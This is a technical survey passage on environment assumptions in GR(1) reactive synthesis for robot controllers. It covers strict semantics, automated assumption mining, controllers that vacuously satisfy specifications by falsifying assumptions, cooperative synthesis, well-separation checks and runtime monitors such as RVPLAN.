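| Round of Y | Without the assumption | With □◇(Aisle clear) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loading/clear, Loading/blocked | Loading/clear, Loading/blocked |
| 2 | adds Aisle/clear | adds Aisle/clear and Assembly/blocked |
| 3 | adds nothing | adds Assembly/clear |

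The computation adds Aisle/clear in round 2 because the robot can step from there into Loading whatever the obstacle does. It can add Assembly/blocked only with the assumption, through the waiting layer X. The robot can wait in that state until the Aisle clears, then enter it in the same step and reach Aisle/clear. If the Aisle never clears, the assumption is false. Round 3 adds Assembly/clear, where the robot either enters the Aisle or, if the obstacle has just moved in, waits in Assembly/blocked.

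The calculation for the goal "robot in Assembly" is symmetric, so with the assumption, all five states remain for both goals, Z does not shrink, and the robot wins from every state. Without the assumption, only Aisle/clear remains for both goals. On the next pass of Z, the robot would have to be able to return to Aisle/clear after reaching a goal, but the obstacle can prevent this by moving into the Aisle. Z becomes empty, so the robot cannot win from any state.

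The resulting controller waits at one end until the Aisle is clear, crosses to the other end, and then does the same in reverse. One clear step is enough for a crossing, because the robot enters during that step and can leave at the next one even if the obstacle returns.

The assumption makes the dependence explicit, but like fairness it is a liveness property, so the user cannot tell from any finite execution that it is false.

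### Strict semantics

Under the ordinary implication A → S, a controller may break its own guarantees as long as A also fails at some point, before or after. GR(1) tools normally use a stricter reading, which Bloem and colleagues call strict realizability:

- If the initial assumptions are true, the initial guarantees must be true.
- If, in addition, the safety assumptions have held at every step so far, the safety guarantees must hold at the current step too.
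- If the initial and safety assumptions hold throughout, and every recurring assumption is true infinitely often, every recurring guarantee must be true infinitely often.

The robot is therefore allowed not to reach Loading if the Aisle never clears again, but it must still not collide with the obstacle.

To see what this rules out, add a safety assumption to the one-route game saying that staff never remove the obstacle while the robot is beside it:

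□(robot in Aisle ∧ Aisle blocked → ○ Aisle blocked)

Under the ordinary implication, a controller could now drive into the blocked Aisle and stay there. The staff would then have to leave the obstacle in place, so the Aisle would never be clear again. That would make A false, and A → S would hold despite the collision. Under strict semantics the same controller loses, because the robot broke a safety guarantee while the environment had kept all its safety assumptions.

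Bloem and colleagues also give an example in which neither the assumption nor the guarantee can hold forever. The environment must keep increasing a number that has ten possible values, and the controller must keep increasing one that has five. The specification is realizable under the ordinary implication, because the environment must eventually fail, but unrealizable under strict semantics, because the controller fails first. They prefer the strict result because it shows the designer that the controller cannot keep its own safety guarantee.

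Every controller that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the ordinary implication, but the converse is false. Under strict semantics, a controller can still obey all its safety guarantees while making a recurring assumption false, and a separate test checks for this.

### What happens on an excluded input

If a safety assumption fails, the strict conditions require nothing of the robot from then on. In the construction Bloem and colleagues use to prove their algorithm correct, the controller's output is arbitrary after an input that the assumptions exclude. When they turn a strategy into a hardware circuit, they use this freedom to reduce the number of logic gates, so the circuit's response to a broken assumption may be a side effect of that reduction.

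The robot controllers of Kress-Gazit and colleagues have transitions only for inputs that the assumptions allow. In their example, a robot looks for a character called Nemo in a workspace with 12 regions, and the specification includes the assumption that it can detect him only in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, the controller has no transition for that input. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expect that execution will most likely halt. A halt may be inconvenient, but somebody is likely to notice it.

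Maoz and Ringert's forklift kept running. In the version that read its sensors continuously, two assumptions failed because of unreliable readings:

- One assumption said that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift is stopping. The sensor falsely reported a station, the forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station. The forklift then went into an endless loop of stopping.
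- Another assumption said that the forklift meets at most two low obstacles between stations. An ultrasonic reading flickered around its threshold and produced more than two. The forklift then drove forward and no longer stopped for obstacles.

The second failure is more alarming. Once the assumption about the number of obstacles proved false, the robot was no longer required to avoid hitting them, because a single false safety assumption cancels every guarantee, including those the robot could still have kept.

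### Assumptions that the designer writes

In the approach of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the designer supplies the assumptions along with the task. In the Nemo example, the designer assumes that the robot does not sense Nemo at the start and that the sensor value does not change in any region other than 1, 3, 5 and 8. The specification does not assume that any event recurs, and it allows Nemo to be present or absent. Both assumptions describe the sensor and the starting situation, so the designer could have written them before running any synthesis tool.

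Designers often learn that they need another assumption only when the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable. In the one-route game, for example, a designer is unlikely to think of writing "the Aisle is clear again and again" until an obstacle has stayed there, either in the analysis or in the building. The tool can supply a counterstrategy, which the designer can study to find the missing assumption.

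This becomes laborious as specifications grow. Maoz and Ringert added a signal to the forklift that lets the lift motor acknowledge that it has finished, and the specification became unrealizable. The counterstrategy had 3,735 states, and the code their tool generated for exploring it was too large to compile. They worked through a text printout instead and found that the environment could acknowledge the same lift twice in a row, which made the controller lose track of whether it was carrying cargo. They fixed this by adding an assumption that forbids two acknowledgements in a row.

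### Computing a sufficient assumption

When a specification is unrealizable, a program can also look for the missing assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an assumption about the environment that makes the specification realizable. They require that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. This excludes the assumption "false" and any assumption that the controller can break by itself, either of which would make every specification realizable. Among the remaining assumptions, they look for the one that restricts the environment least.

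One of their examples is a controller that must eventually grant every request but must not issue a grant in the step after a grant or a "cancel" signal. The environment wins by sending "cancel" at every step. The assumption □¬cancel makes the specification realizable, but the resulting controller would simply ignore the cancel signal. A weaker assumption also suffices:

□(request → ○◇(¬cancel ∨ grant))

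This requires the environment to stop cancelling at some point only while a request is unanswered.

There may be no single weakest assumption. In another of their examples, restated here with a lamp and two buttons, a controller must either keep the lamp lit until somebody presses button 1 or keep it dark until somebody presses button 2. If it may assume that somebody will eventually press button 1, it can succeed by keeping the lamp lit, and if it may assume the same of button 2, it can succeed by keeping the lamp dark. But if it may assume only that somebody will eventually press at least one of the buttons, it has to choose between lit and dark without knowing which button that will be.

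Chatterjee and colleagues work on the graph of the game in two steps. The first step finds the states from which the specification could still come true if the environment and the controller cooperated, and forbids every environment move that leaves this set. The smallest set of moves that must be forbidden is unique, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time. The second step selects some of the environment's remaining moves and requires them to be fair, meaning that if the play visits a state infinitely often, the environment must make the selected moves from that state infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient selection is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds a selection that would no longer be sufficient if any move were dropped.

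In the one-route game, the first step would forbid nothing, because the obstacle can always cooperate by leaving the Aisle. The second step would have to select the obstacle's move out of the Aisle both when the robot waits in Assembly and when it waits in Loading. In this game, these fairness conditions amount to □◇(Aisle clear), the assumption added by hand above.

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) refine the idea of assuming as little as possible. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, they compute assumptions that express the "adequate cooperation" the controller needs from the environment.

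### Mining assumptions from counterstrategies

In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), Alur, Moarref and Topcu object that the assumptions Chatterjee and colleagues compute are automata, which may have no equivalent LTL formula and may be hard to understand. They instead look for short GR(1) formulas that rule out the environment's counterstrategy.

Alur and colleagues build on a 2011 method by Li, Dworkin and Seshia. In that method, the user writes templates, which are formulas with blanks for variables. The program fills in the blanks in every possible way, finds a formula that is true of the counterstrategy, and adds its negation to the assumptions A. The environment can then no longer follow that counterstrategy without violating an assumption. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables the user allows.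 Alur and colleagues reduce this search by deriving the formulas from the counterstrategy's graph, so the user only has to say which variables may appear.

Their method is easy to follow in the one-route game, where the counterstrategy is a single state, "Aisle blocked", repeated forever. Three formulas are true of it, and their negations are candidate assumptions:

| True of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption |
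|---|---|
| ◇□(Aisle blocked) | □◇(Aisle clear) |
| ◇(Aisle blocked) | □(Aisle clear) |
| ◇(Aisle blocked ∧ ○ Aisle blocked) | □(Aisle blocked → ○ Aisle clear) |

The program discards any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions, since every controller would then satisfy A → S vacuously. It adds one of the remaining candidates and tests whether the specification is now realizable. If not, it computes a new counterstrategy and repeats, up to a depth that the user sets. Here each of the three candidates makes the specification realizable on its own, although they are very different assumptions about the building.

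Alur and colleagues met the same situation with a lift that must keep visiting every floor but may go up only when somebody has pressed a button. The counterstrategy is never to press one. Their program proposed assuming either that people press some button infinitely often or that somebody presses a button after every step without a request. Either assumption makes the specification realizable, but they judge the first more reasonable.

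One test of whether the method finds sensible assumptions used a specification of a communication bus on a chip, with the assumption that the receiving device is ready infinitely often deleted. The program proposed the deleted assumption again. It also proposed a repair under which one of the devices never requests the bus after the first step, which makes the controller's task possible by removing much of it.

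Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) add a procedure for finding minimal sets of assumptions, which contain only assumptions needed for realizability. The assumptions in a minimal set can still be false of the robot's surroundings.

### Choosing assumptions because synthesis needs them

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) object in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that much of the literature describes only the aspects of the environment that synthesis or verification needs. They warn that assumptions may be "engineered primarily to support controller realisability" and fail to describe the environment in which the system will run.

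The objection is correct as a matter of logic. A realizability check establishes that A is sufficient for S, and if A is sufficient, so is every stronger assumption. Successful synthesis is therefore not evidence that A is true. A tool that searches for assumptions until synthesis succeeds in effect finds conditions under which the task would be possible.

Georgescu and colleagues give the example of an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus. A third party can lock the arbiter, and while it is locked it must not grant access. Adding the assumption that the arbiter is never locked, □(active), makes the specification realizable. But if the third party locks it at the first step, the controller no longer has to satisfy any guarantee. The much weaker assumption that the arbiter is unlocked infinitely often, □◇(active), would have been enough to preserve all the guarantees.

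Choosing the weakest sufficient candidate is thus the obvious first defence, because a weaker assumption is true in more buildings, but it can also be harder to check. In the one-route game, □(Aisle clear) implies □(Aisle blocked → ○ Aisle clear), which in turn implies □◇(Aisle clear). The last is the weakest of the three and the only one that no monitor can refute.

A bounded assumption, like the limit on failed attempts at move_1, is a compromise. If the obstacle never blocks the Aisle for more than 100 steps in a row, □◇(Aisle clear) follows, so the game remains realizable. The designer can also compare the 100-step limit with records of how long obstacles have blocked the Aisle, but the specification needs a few extra variables to count the steps.

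It also helps to judge each assumption separately from the controller. Alur and colleagues leave the choice among candidates to the user, who can check them against the intended design. The user has to ask whether an assumption is true of the building, not only whether it looks like a natural repair. A warehouse manager who knows nothing about synthesis can say whether pallets stay in the Aisle over the weekend. If they do, the assumption can become an instruction to the staff, so that somebody is responsible for making it true.

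A designer can sometimes write an exception into the guarantee instead of adding an assumption. Maoz and Ringert require that, again and again, the forklift drops cargo, somebody is pressing its emergency button, or there is a low obstacle, rather than assuming that nobody presses the button. A reader can see the exception in the statement of the task, but the result can be weaker than a guarantee with an assumption. If the one-route robot's goal became □◇(robot in Loading ∨ Aisle blocked), an obstacle that entered the Aisle briefly once an hour would let the robot meet the goal without ever making a delivery. Under the assumption □◇(Aisle clear), the robot would still have to deliver, because the Aisle would be clear between the obstacle's appearances.

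Examining the finished controller can reveal some of the remaining problems. Conner and colleagues' software checks each synthesized strategy for deadlocks and for cycles from which the strategy cannot reach the intended goal. If it finds either, it does not produce an executable controller. They found such cycles in realizable strategies, and some of the cycles arose from one way of writing the assumption that a repeatedly attempted action eventually succeeds. The check compares the strategy with the designer's goal inside the model, so it cannot detect assumptions that are false in the real world.

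Maoz and Ringert found one faulty assumption only by running the robot. An early specification assumed that whenever the forklift turns, its distance sensor reads clear at the next step. Synthesis succeeded, and they found nothing wrong when they inspected the controller. When they ran it, the forklift drove into a corner of the room, turned to face the other wall, and stopped. They weakened the assumption to say that turning eventually leads to a clear reading, but with the new controller the forklift turned once and then waited for the obstacle to go away. The final version assumes that the way becomes clear if the forklift keeps turning or backing up, which makes the robot responsible for getting out of the corner.

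## Controllers that make their own assumptions false

Under strict semantics, a controller cannot break a safety guarantee as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions, but the controller can still satisfy its specification by making a recurring assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares controllers that exploit their assumptions to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

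In the formal example, the environment sends requests and the controller issues grants. The formula uses the "weak until" operator, W, which is like "until" (U) except that φ W ψ is also true if φ stays true forever and ψ never becomes true.

A = □◇request ∧ □(request → ○(¬request W grant))

S = □(request → ○ grant)

Under A, requests keep coming, but after each one the environment waits for a grant before sending another. S requires a grant in the step after every request.

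A controller that never grants a request satisfies A → S because the environment then always violates A. The environment violates the second half of A if it sends more than one request, and the first half if it sends one or none.

Strict semantics rules this controller out because it breaks S one step after the first request, when the environment has not yet broken the safety half of A. But if the designer relaxes the deadline and writes S as □(request → ◇ grant), no finite execution can violate S. The environment keeps the safety half of A by sending no second request, which makes □◇request false, so strict semantics no longer requires the controller to meet its recurring guarantee. The relaxed specification therefore accepts a useless controller that the original rejects.

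The robot in the one-route game cannot make its assumption false, because the obstacle can leave the Aisle whatever the robot does. A controller can do so when the environment needs something from the controller to satisfy the assumption, as it needs grants here.

### Four goals for handling assumptions

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized controller:

- *Be Correct!* If the environment fulfils the assumptions, the controller fulfils the guarantees.
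- *Don't be Lazy!* The controller fulfils the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- *Never Give Up!* If the controller cannot fulfil the guarantees against every behaviour of the environment, it tries to fulfil them when it can.
- *Cooperate!* Where possible, the controller allows or helps the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

Plain A → S meets only the first goal, because it gives a synthesis tool no basis for ranking the runs that satisfy it.

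This allows a controller to stop trying to meet its guarantees once an assumption fails. In one of their examples, a flight control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, the implication is already satisfied, so the system may stop serving planes altogether, although it could have answered a little more slowly or ignored only the extra plane. The forklift that stopped avoiding obstacles after a false sensor reading failed in the same way.

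The implication also does not make the tool look for a controller that keeps trying when success depends on what the environment happens to do. For the guarantee □◇(o ∧ ○i), where the controller sets o and the environment sets i, a synthesis tool reports "unrealizable". A controller that sets o as often as possible is more likely to meet the guarantee than one that never sets it, but the tool returns neither. The request example shows that A → S does not require cooperation.

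Bloem and colleagues compare eleven approaches against these goals and find that none meets all four. They consider strict semantics partly cooperative because it blocks some forced violations. Robust and resilient synthesis address laziness by making controllers tolerate certain violations, but the controllers are still designed for the worst-case environment.

### Assumptions that the environment can keep

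A designer can try to prevent this before synthesis by rejecting assumptions that the controller can break. Aminof and colleagues call an assumption consistent if some environment can keep it true whatever the agent does, a condition that Chatterjee and colleagues also set. "The agent eventually performs this action" is inconsistent, because the agent may never perform it. Fairness is consistent, because an environment that cycles through the possible outcomes of each action satisfies it however the agent behaves. The assumption about requests is inconsistent, because an agent that never grants makes it false whatever the environment does.

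To check that an assumption A is consistent, a program solves a synthesis problem with the roles swapped, looking for an environment strategy that achieves A whatever the agent does. For LTL assumptions this check is 2EXPTIME-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as synthesizing the controller.

Once A is consistent, Aminof and colleagues ask the agent to achieve S only against environment strategies that keep A true whatever the agent does. More agent strategies meet this condition than achieve A → S, but Aminof and colleagues prove that a strategy of one kind exists exactly when a strategy of the other kind does. If no agent strategy achieves A → S, the environment has a strategy that makes A true and S false whatever the agent does. The agent would have to achieve S against that environment strategy to meet the condition, and it cannot. Ordinary synthesis for A → S therefore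 solves the problem.

Even if A is consistent, the resulting agent may still make it false. Here is one of Aminof and colleagues' examples, restated with a bell and a door. At the first step the environment may ring the bell, and the agent then decides whether to open the door. The assumption A is that if the bell rings, the agent opens the door. The goal S is that if the bell rings, the door stays shut. A is consistent because the environment can make it true by not ringing the bell. If the bell does ring, the agent can satisfy A → S only by keeping the door shut, which makes A false.

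### The well-separation check

Well-separation is stricter than consistency. Consistency requires only that the environment can keep its assumptions true from the start if it chooses its moves well. In a well-separated specification, the controller cannot force a violation from any state that the environment can reach by legal moves.

Conner and colleagues implemented a check for this in the synthesizer *slugs*, following an algorithm by Maoz and Ringert. The program leaves A unchanged, replaces the initial and safety guarantees in S with true and the recurring guarantee with false, and then solves the resulting GR(1) game.

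In this game the controller may do anything it likes, but it can never satisfy □◇false, so it wins only if an assumption fails. In the triple fixpoint for GR(1) games, the condition gⱼ is now false and the term that contains Z disappears:

μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X))]

This leaves the states where the controller can keep some recurring assumption aᵢ false forever, those where the environment has no legal move, and those from which the controller can force play into a state of either kind. If the environment can reach any of these states, the specification is not well-separated.

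In the request example, the controller wins this game from every initial choice the environment can make. Such a specification is also inconsistent in Aminof and colleagues' sense. In other specifications, the controller can force a violation only from certain later states. This is true of the one-route game once it includes the assumption that staff never remove the obstacle while the robot is beside it. The game's assumptions are consistent, because an obstacle that never enters the Aisle satisfies them all. But the check also covers the state in which the robot has driven in beside the obstacle. The robot can keep the Aisle blocked by staying there, so the specification is not well-separated.

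Strict semantics already rules out that move, so the warning is harmless here. It arises only because the check replaces the robot's safety guarantee with "true". A failed check therefore does not prove that a real controller could exploit the weakness.

Some failures are easy to repair by hand. In the request example, the designer can excuse the environment from sending new requests while it is waiting for an answer:

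□◇(request ∨ request outstanding)

The environment can now keep its assumptions whatever the controller does. If the controller never answers a request, A stays true and S is false, so the useless controller loses. The repair is simple because the designer knows which of the environment's actions depend on the controller. These dependencies are harder to see in larger specifications, so researchers have also changed the synthesis algorithm.

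### Cooperative synthesis

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers by how far they secure both A and S. Its example is an IT provider whose contract covers a customer's computer. Whenever the computer breaks, the provider must eventually deliver a new one, or get it working again and bring free printing supplies. The provider may assume that traffic blockades on the way to the customer always clear, and that a technician who can get through will eventually fix the computer. But the provider can also block the road itself.

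| What the provider does | What this achieves |
|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | A → S, only because A is false |
| Blocks the road but keeps delivering supplies | A → S, and S may still come true, since the computer may start working by itself |
| Keeps the road open and sends a technician with supplies | A → S, and A may still come true |
| Blocks the road but keeps delivering new computers | S in every case, although A is false |
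| Keeps the road open and keeps delivering new computers | S in every case, and A may still come true |

A property "may still come true" if, after every finite part of a run, the controller leaves at least one continuation on which the property is true of the whole run. Bloem and colleagues combine such conditions with the requirement that A, S or A → S be true on every run, which gives 128 candidate levels of cooperation. Many of these are equivalent, leaving 14 distinct levels, not counting the trivial one.

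The algorithm builds a controller that works at the highest achievable level and moves up when the environment allows it. Suppose a controller can meet its guarantees only by asking the environment to carry out some procedure at least once, and the environment might violate A by getting it wrong. Once the environment has carried out the procedure correctly, the controller need not ask again and can keep A within reach from then on. Levels below A → S give the controller something to aim for when it cannot enforce the implication, which serves the goal of never giving up.

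For LTL specifications, the algorithm has the same doubly exponential worst case as ordinary synthesis. In practice its automata are larger, so synthesis can take longer and produce bigger controllers.

The ranking does not settle every choice. The provider who sends a technician leaves A possible without guaranteeing S, while the one who blocks the road and delivers new computers guarantees S but makes A impossible. Neither ranks above the other, so the user has to supply a preference. Bloem and colleagues left procedures for other specification languages and an evaluation on industrial applications to future work.

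### Environmentally friendly synthesis

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, concentrate on one form of cooperation and keep the efficiency of GR(1). Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls block movement between the rows except in the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. It shares the maze with a moving obstacle, and neither can enter a cell that the other occupies. The assumption is that the obstacle keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, so it must keep leaving the middle column.

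Given this specification, *slugs* produced a controller that makes the robot wait for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drive into the lower left cell and stay there forever. The obstacle can never visit that cell again, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit anything. If the obstacle does not move immediately, the robot parks in the middle column instead.

Majumdar and colleagues require a controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite part of a run, the environment can still satisfy its recurring assumptions. Meeting this requirement depends on all the runs the controller allows, because the continuation that satisfies the assumptions may not be the one that happens. A designer therefore cannot express the requirement by adding an LTL formula to A or S.

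Their algorithm adds a fourth layer, W, to the fixpoint:

νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. μW. [(gⱼ ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Cond(W, X ∧ ¬aᵢ))]

Cond(P, Q) contains the states from which some legal step leads into P and the controller can force the next state into P or Q. The ordinary algorithm lets the robot wait anywhere it can keep aᵢ false. With the extra layer, it may wait only where some path still leads towards gⱼ, so it may not park forever in the lower left cell.

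The algorithm also requires every run that satisfies all the guarantees to satisfy the recurring assumptions. If a preliminary check finds that some assumption could fail on such a run, the program adds that assumption to the guarantees.

The new algorithm has the same worst-case bound on the number of set operations as ordinary GR(1) synthesis, on the order of nmN², but it was about ten times slower on the maze examples. With 3 columns and 20 rows, ordinary synthesis took 21 seconds and returned a controller with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and returned a non-conflicting controller with 5,799 states. The difference in size is mostly because the ordinary controller parks the robot where it blocks the obstacle, while the non-conflicting one carries out the task. Majumdar and colleagues also let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot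 could no longer block it. Ordinary synthesis then needed 3,926 states and the new algorithm 6,000, but the new algorithm was still slower, at 163 seconds against 37.

A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment some way to satisfy the controller's assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues imagine that the obstacle must return to the lower left to recharge its battery before it can go to the upper right. The maze model does not include the battery, and at one stage their robot blocks the way back. The model still has a route to the upper right, but the real obstacle can't use it without recharging. Majumdar and colleagues also leave open what to do when no non-conflicting controller exists, and how to extend the method efficiently beyond GR(1).

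### Retrying robots that abandon the task

The maze was built to show the problem, but Conner and colleagues encountered it in specifications for robot supervisors, which choose a robot's next action each time the previous one reports success or failure. Their four domains were a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that delivers items in a house, and a quadcopter. The coffee maker and the delivery robot each had a simpler and a more complex version, which made six comparisons.

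In each comparison they varied how the specification represents actions as variables, which mainly affected speed, and how it deals with failed attempts. The formulation they call Fair-Outcome adds an assumption for every action that can fail:

□◇(attempt → ○ success)

The alternative, System-Goal, adds no assumption and weakens the guarantee:

□◇(goal ∨ some attempt fails)

They also tested both with a memory variable, "pending", which becomes true when the robot attempts an action and stays true until the action succeeds. In Fair-Outcome, "pending" then replaces "attempt" in the assumption. Results for three of the comparisons were the same under both representations of actions:

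| Treatment of failed attempts | Coffee maker with failures | River crossing | Delivery robot, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-Goal, with or without memory | Working controller | Working controller | Working controller |
| Fair-Outcome without memory | Working controller | Unrealizable | Unrealizable |
| Fair-Outcome with memory | Working controller | Working controller | Realizable, but the controller can abandon the task |

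Fair-Outcome without memory fails in the river crossing and the delivery task because the robot must log each failed move before it tries again. While it is logging, it is not attempting to move, so "attempt → ○ success" is true at that step. The environment can therefore make every move fail without violating the assumption. The coffee maker does not have to log failures and can retry immediately.

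Adding the memory variable removes this excuse for the environment but creates one for the controller. If the robot stops attempting an action after a failure, the action can never succeed and "pending" stays true forever. The assumption is then false, and the robot no longer has to reach its goal. In the repaired request example, the variable for outstanding requests instead excuses the environment while the environment waits for the controller.

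For the delivery robot, synthesis produced a controller that makes its own assumptions false in all 44 trials, which covered both representations and 22 orders of declaring the variables. One of these controllers had twelve traps, including a cycle of three states in which the robot keeps trying to put an item down and never again tries to move. Memory use and running time were not clear signs of the problem. Peak memory was within 6% of that for the System-Goal controllers, and deciding realizability took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

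Requiring the robot to keep trying did not fix this in the delivery and coffee-maker specifications. When Conner and colleagues added the guarantee □◇(pending → attempt) for every such action, the controllers had the same states and transitions as before, including the delivery robot's trap. Once the robot has made an assumption false, it no longer has to meet the new recurring guarantee either.

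The well-separation check flagged Fair-Outcome with memory in all three comparisons, although the coffee and river controllers worked. In the delivery task it also flagged every other specification except a trivial one about movement alone. These additional warnings came from assumptions that the robot never carries two items at once. The check had removed the rule that stops the robot from grabbing a second item, so it included states that no synthesized controller would enter. Conner and colleagues rewrote these assumptions to constrain the next state instead of the current one and tested seven specifications in both versions. The controllers did not change, but all the specifications except the two with traps became well-separated.

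The well-separation check therefore works best as a prompt to examine the assumptions. Finding out whether a particular controller abandons its task requires inspecting the controller itself, as Conner and colleagues' auditor does. The auditor looks for deadlocks and for cycles from which no path leads to the goal. It also checks that each attempted action reports exactly one outcome and that no action fails more times in a row than a stated limit allows.

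A completed audit provably finds every defect of these kinds and raises no false alarms. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the state machine. If the audit runs out of time, the software reports it as incomplete but can still produce a controller for testing.

A clean audit does not prove that the robot will reach its goal. A cycle passes if some path leads out of it towards the goal, even if the robot could go round the cycle forever. Ruling that out would require analysing the controller together with its fairness assumptions. The result also depends on which states the designer counts as the goal. For the quadcopter, the goal was "finished or failed", so a clean audit means that the flight can always still end, whether or not the mission succeeds.

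Within the computing time available, only System-Goal without memory gave executable controllers under both representations in all six comparisons, and Conner and colleagues recommend it together with an audit. However, its guarantee that the robot reaches its goal holds only if finitely many attempts fail. If one attempt fails every hour forever, the robot can satisfy the specification without delivering anything, even if every other attempt succeeds.

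## Detecting a violated assumption during execution

A robot can compare its model with its sensor readings while it acts. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, call this execution monitoring, a term they also use for the robot's recovery from any discrepancy. In their simulation, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" while another agent interferes. After each step, the monitor receives a report of what the other agent did and tests whether the rest of the program can still reach its goal. When the agent covers one "m" and one "o", the robot carries on because it has spares. When the agent covers the last free "o", the monitor adds a step to move the covering block to the table.

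This kind of monitor has to search for a way to complete the program whenever something unexpected happens. A written assumption allows a simpler check because it specifies in advance which observations violate it.

### Checking an assumption at each step

Meng and Kress-Gazit generate their monitor from the safety assumptions in a GR(1) specification. Because of the GR(1) form, the monitor can check whether the condition ψ in an assumption □ψ holds at a step using only the inputs before and after the step and the skill the robot was executing. It does not have to store the history of the run.

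A compiler parses each ψ and translates it into a constraint for Z3, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. At run time, the monitor combines ψ with the observed value of every variable and passes the resulting formula to Z3. If no assignment makes it true, the observation contradicts ψ. Because the observation fixes every variable, no search is needed, and the check amounts to evaluating ψ once.

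In the example with the obstacle, ψ is (obstacle in Walkway → ○ obstacle in Walkway). While the robot is still in Assembly and executing move_1, the obstacle moves, and the monitor receives these items:

- Inputs before: robot in Assembly, obstacle in Walkway
- Skill: move_1
- Inputs after: robot in Assembly, obstacle in Aisle

The left side of the implication is true and the right side is false, so Z3 finds no satisfying assignment. The monitor reports that the static-obstacle assumption is violated, and the robot stops executing move_1 before it enters the Aisle. The user also learns which condition failed.

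Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the monitor on a Hello Robot Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, which carried a cup between two tables while a motion-capture system tracked the objects. In one run they violated three assumptions by moving a stone from one table to another, emptying the cup while the robot was carrying it, and putting a cone in the robot's path. Emptying the cup violated the assumption that a full cup becomes empty only on the assembly table. The monitor detected all three violations, and each time the robot stopped what it was doing.

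The monitor covers only the safety assumptions. The initial condition, that the obstacle starts in the Walkway, needs a separate check before the robot sets off.

The monitor also does not test whether a violation matters. If the robot only has to reach Loading once, an obstacle that enters the Aisle after the robot has arrived is harmless, but it triggers the same alarm as one that enters beforehand. De Giacomo and colleagues' test of the remaining program would let the robot continue, because the result depends on what the robot still has to do. That test requires a search through the rest of the program.

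### Monitoring the preconditions of a plan

In Meng and Kress-Gazit's approach, a person writes the assumptions. A classical plan also relies on an unstated assumption, the planner's prediction that each action's preconditions will be true when the robot reaches that action. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) presents a tool that automatically turns these preconditions into monitors.

Their example is a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid of nine cells. To move right from cell c₀ to cell c₁, the rover must be in c₀, c₁ must be immediately to its right, and c₁ must be empty and free of high radiation. RVPLAN expresses this in past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier steps:

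- Previously: ⊖φ is true if φ was true at the step before.
- Historically: Hφ is true if φ has been true at every step so far.
- Since: φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after that.

A superscript plus marks the event of observing that a fact is true, and a minus the event of observing that it is false. With only the last two preconditions written out, the formula is:

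H(right(c₀, c₁) → ⊖[(¬empty(c₁)⁻ S empty(c₁)⁺) ∧ (¬radiation(c₁)⁺ S radiation(c₁)⁻)])

Whenever the rover moves right from c₀ to c₁, the latest observations before the move must have shown that c₁ was empty and free of radiation.

The monitor can update such a formula cheaply, because the value of "since" depends only on the present step and its own previous value:

φ S ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⊖(φ S ψ))

The monitor stores two truth values for each part of the formula, one for the current step and one for the step before. When a sensor reports that c₁ is empty, the first "since" becomes true and stays true through unrelated events. A report that c₁ is occupied makes it false, and if the rover then moves right from c₀, the monitor reports a violation.

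The monitor therefore also treats a fact as unchanged until an observation contradicts it. If an obstacle enters c₁ and no sensor is pointing that way, the monitor still uses the old reading and raises no alarm. *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes an office delivery robot that stores the time of each observation and discards the observation after a while, so that only recent information enters its plans. A precondition monitor could apply the same rule and require a fresh reading before the rover moves.

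The formula also has no effect until the action occurs. If an obstacle enters c₁ while the rover is still five moves away, the alarm comes only when the rover is about to enter the cell. This avoids an unnecessary alarm if the obstacle leaves first, but the rover cannot reroute early. The alarm can prevent a collision only if the monitor receives the action before the motors start.

RVPLAN does not check the effects of actions. If the rover's wheels slip during a move, the monitor reports nothing until an action requires the rover to be in the new cell. Ferrando and Cardoso point out that one action's effects are mostly the next one's preconditions, so the delay is usually short. Monitoring effects directly would require specifying a time interval within which each effect has to appear.

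RVPLAN can build a monitor for one plan or for a whole planning domain. The per-plan version contains a formula for each action in the plan, with the particular cells and objects filled in. The per-domain version contains a formula for each type of action and applies it to all objects, so it stays valid when the rover replans. Ferrando and Cardoso measured three times for each:

| | Per-plan monitor | Per-domain monitor |
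|---|---|---|
| Writing the formulas | Under 0.1 seconds, growing with plan length | Under 0.1 seconds, whatever the plan length |
| Building the monitor | Faster for plans of up to about 70 actions | Faster for longer plans, because the time is constant |
| Checking a run | Grows linearly with the number of events | Also grows linearly, but more slowly |

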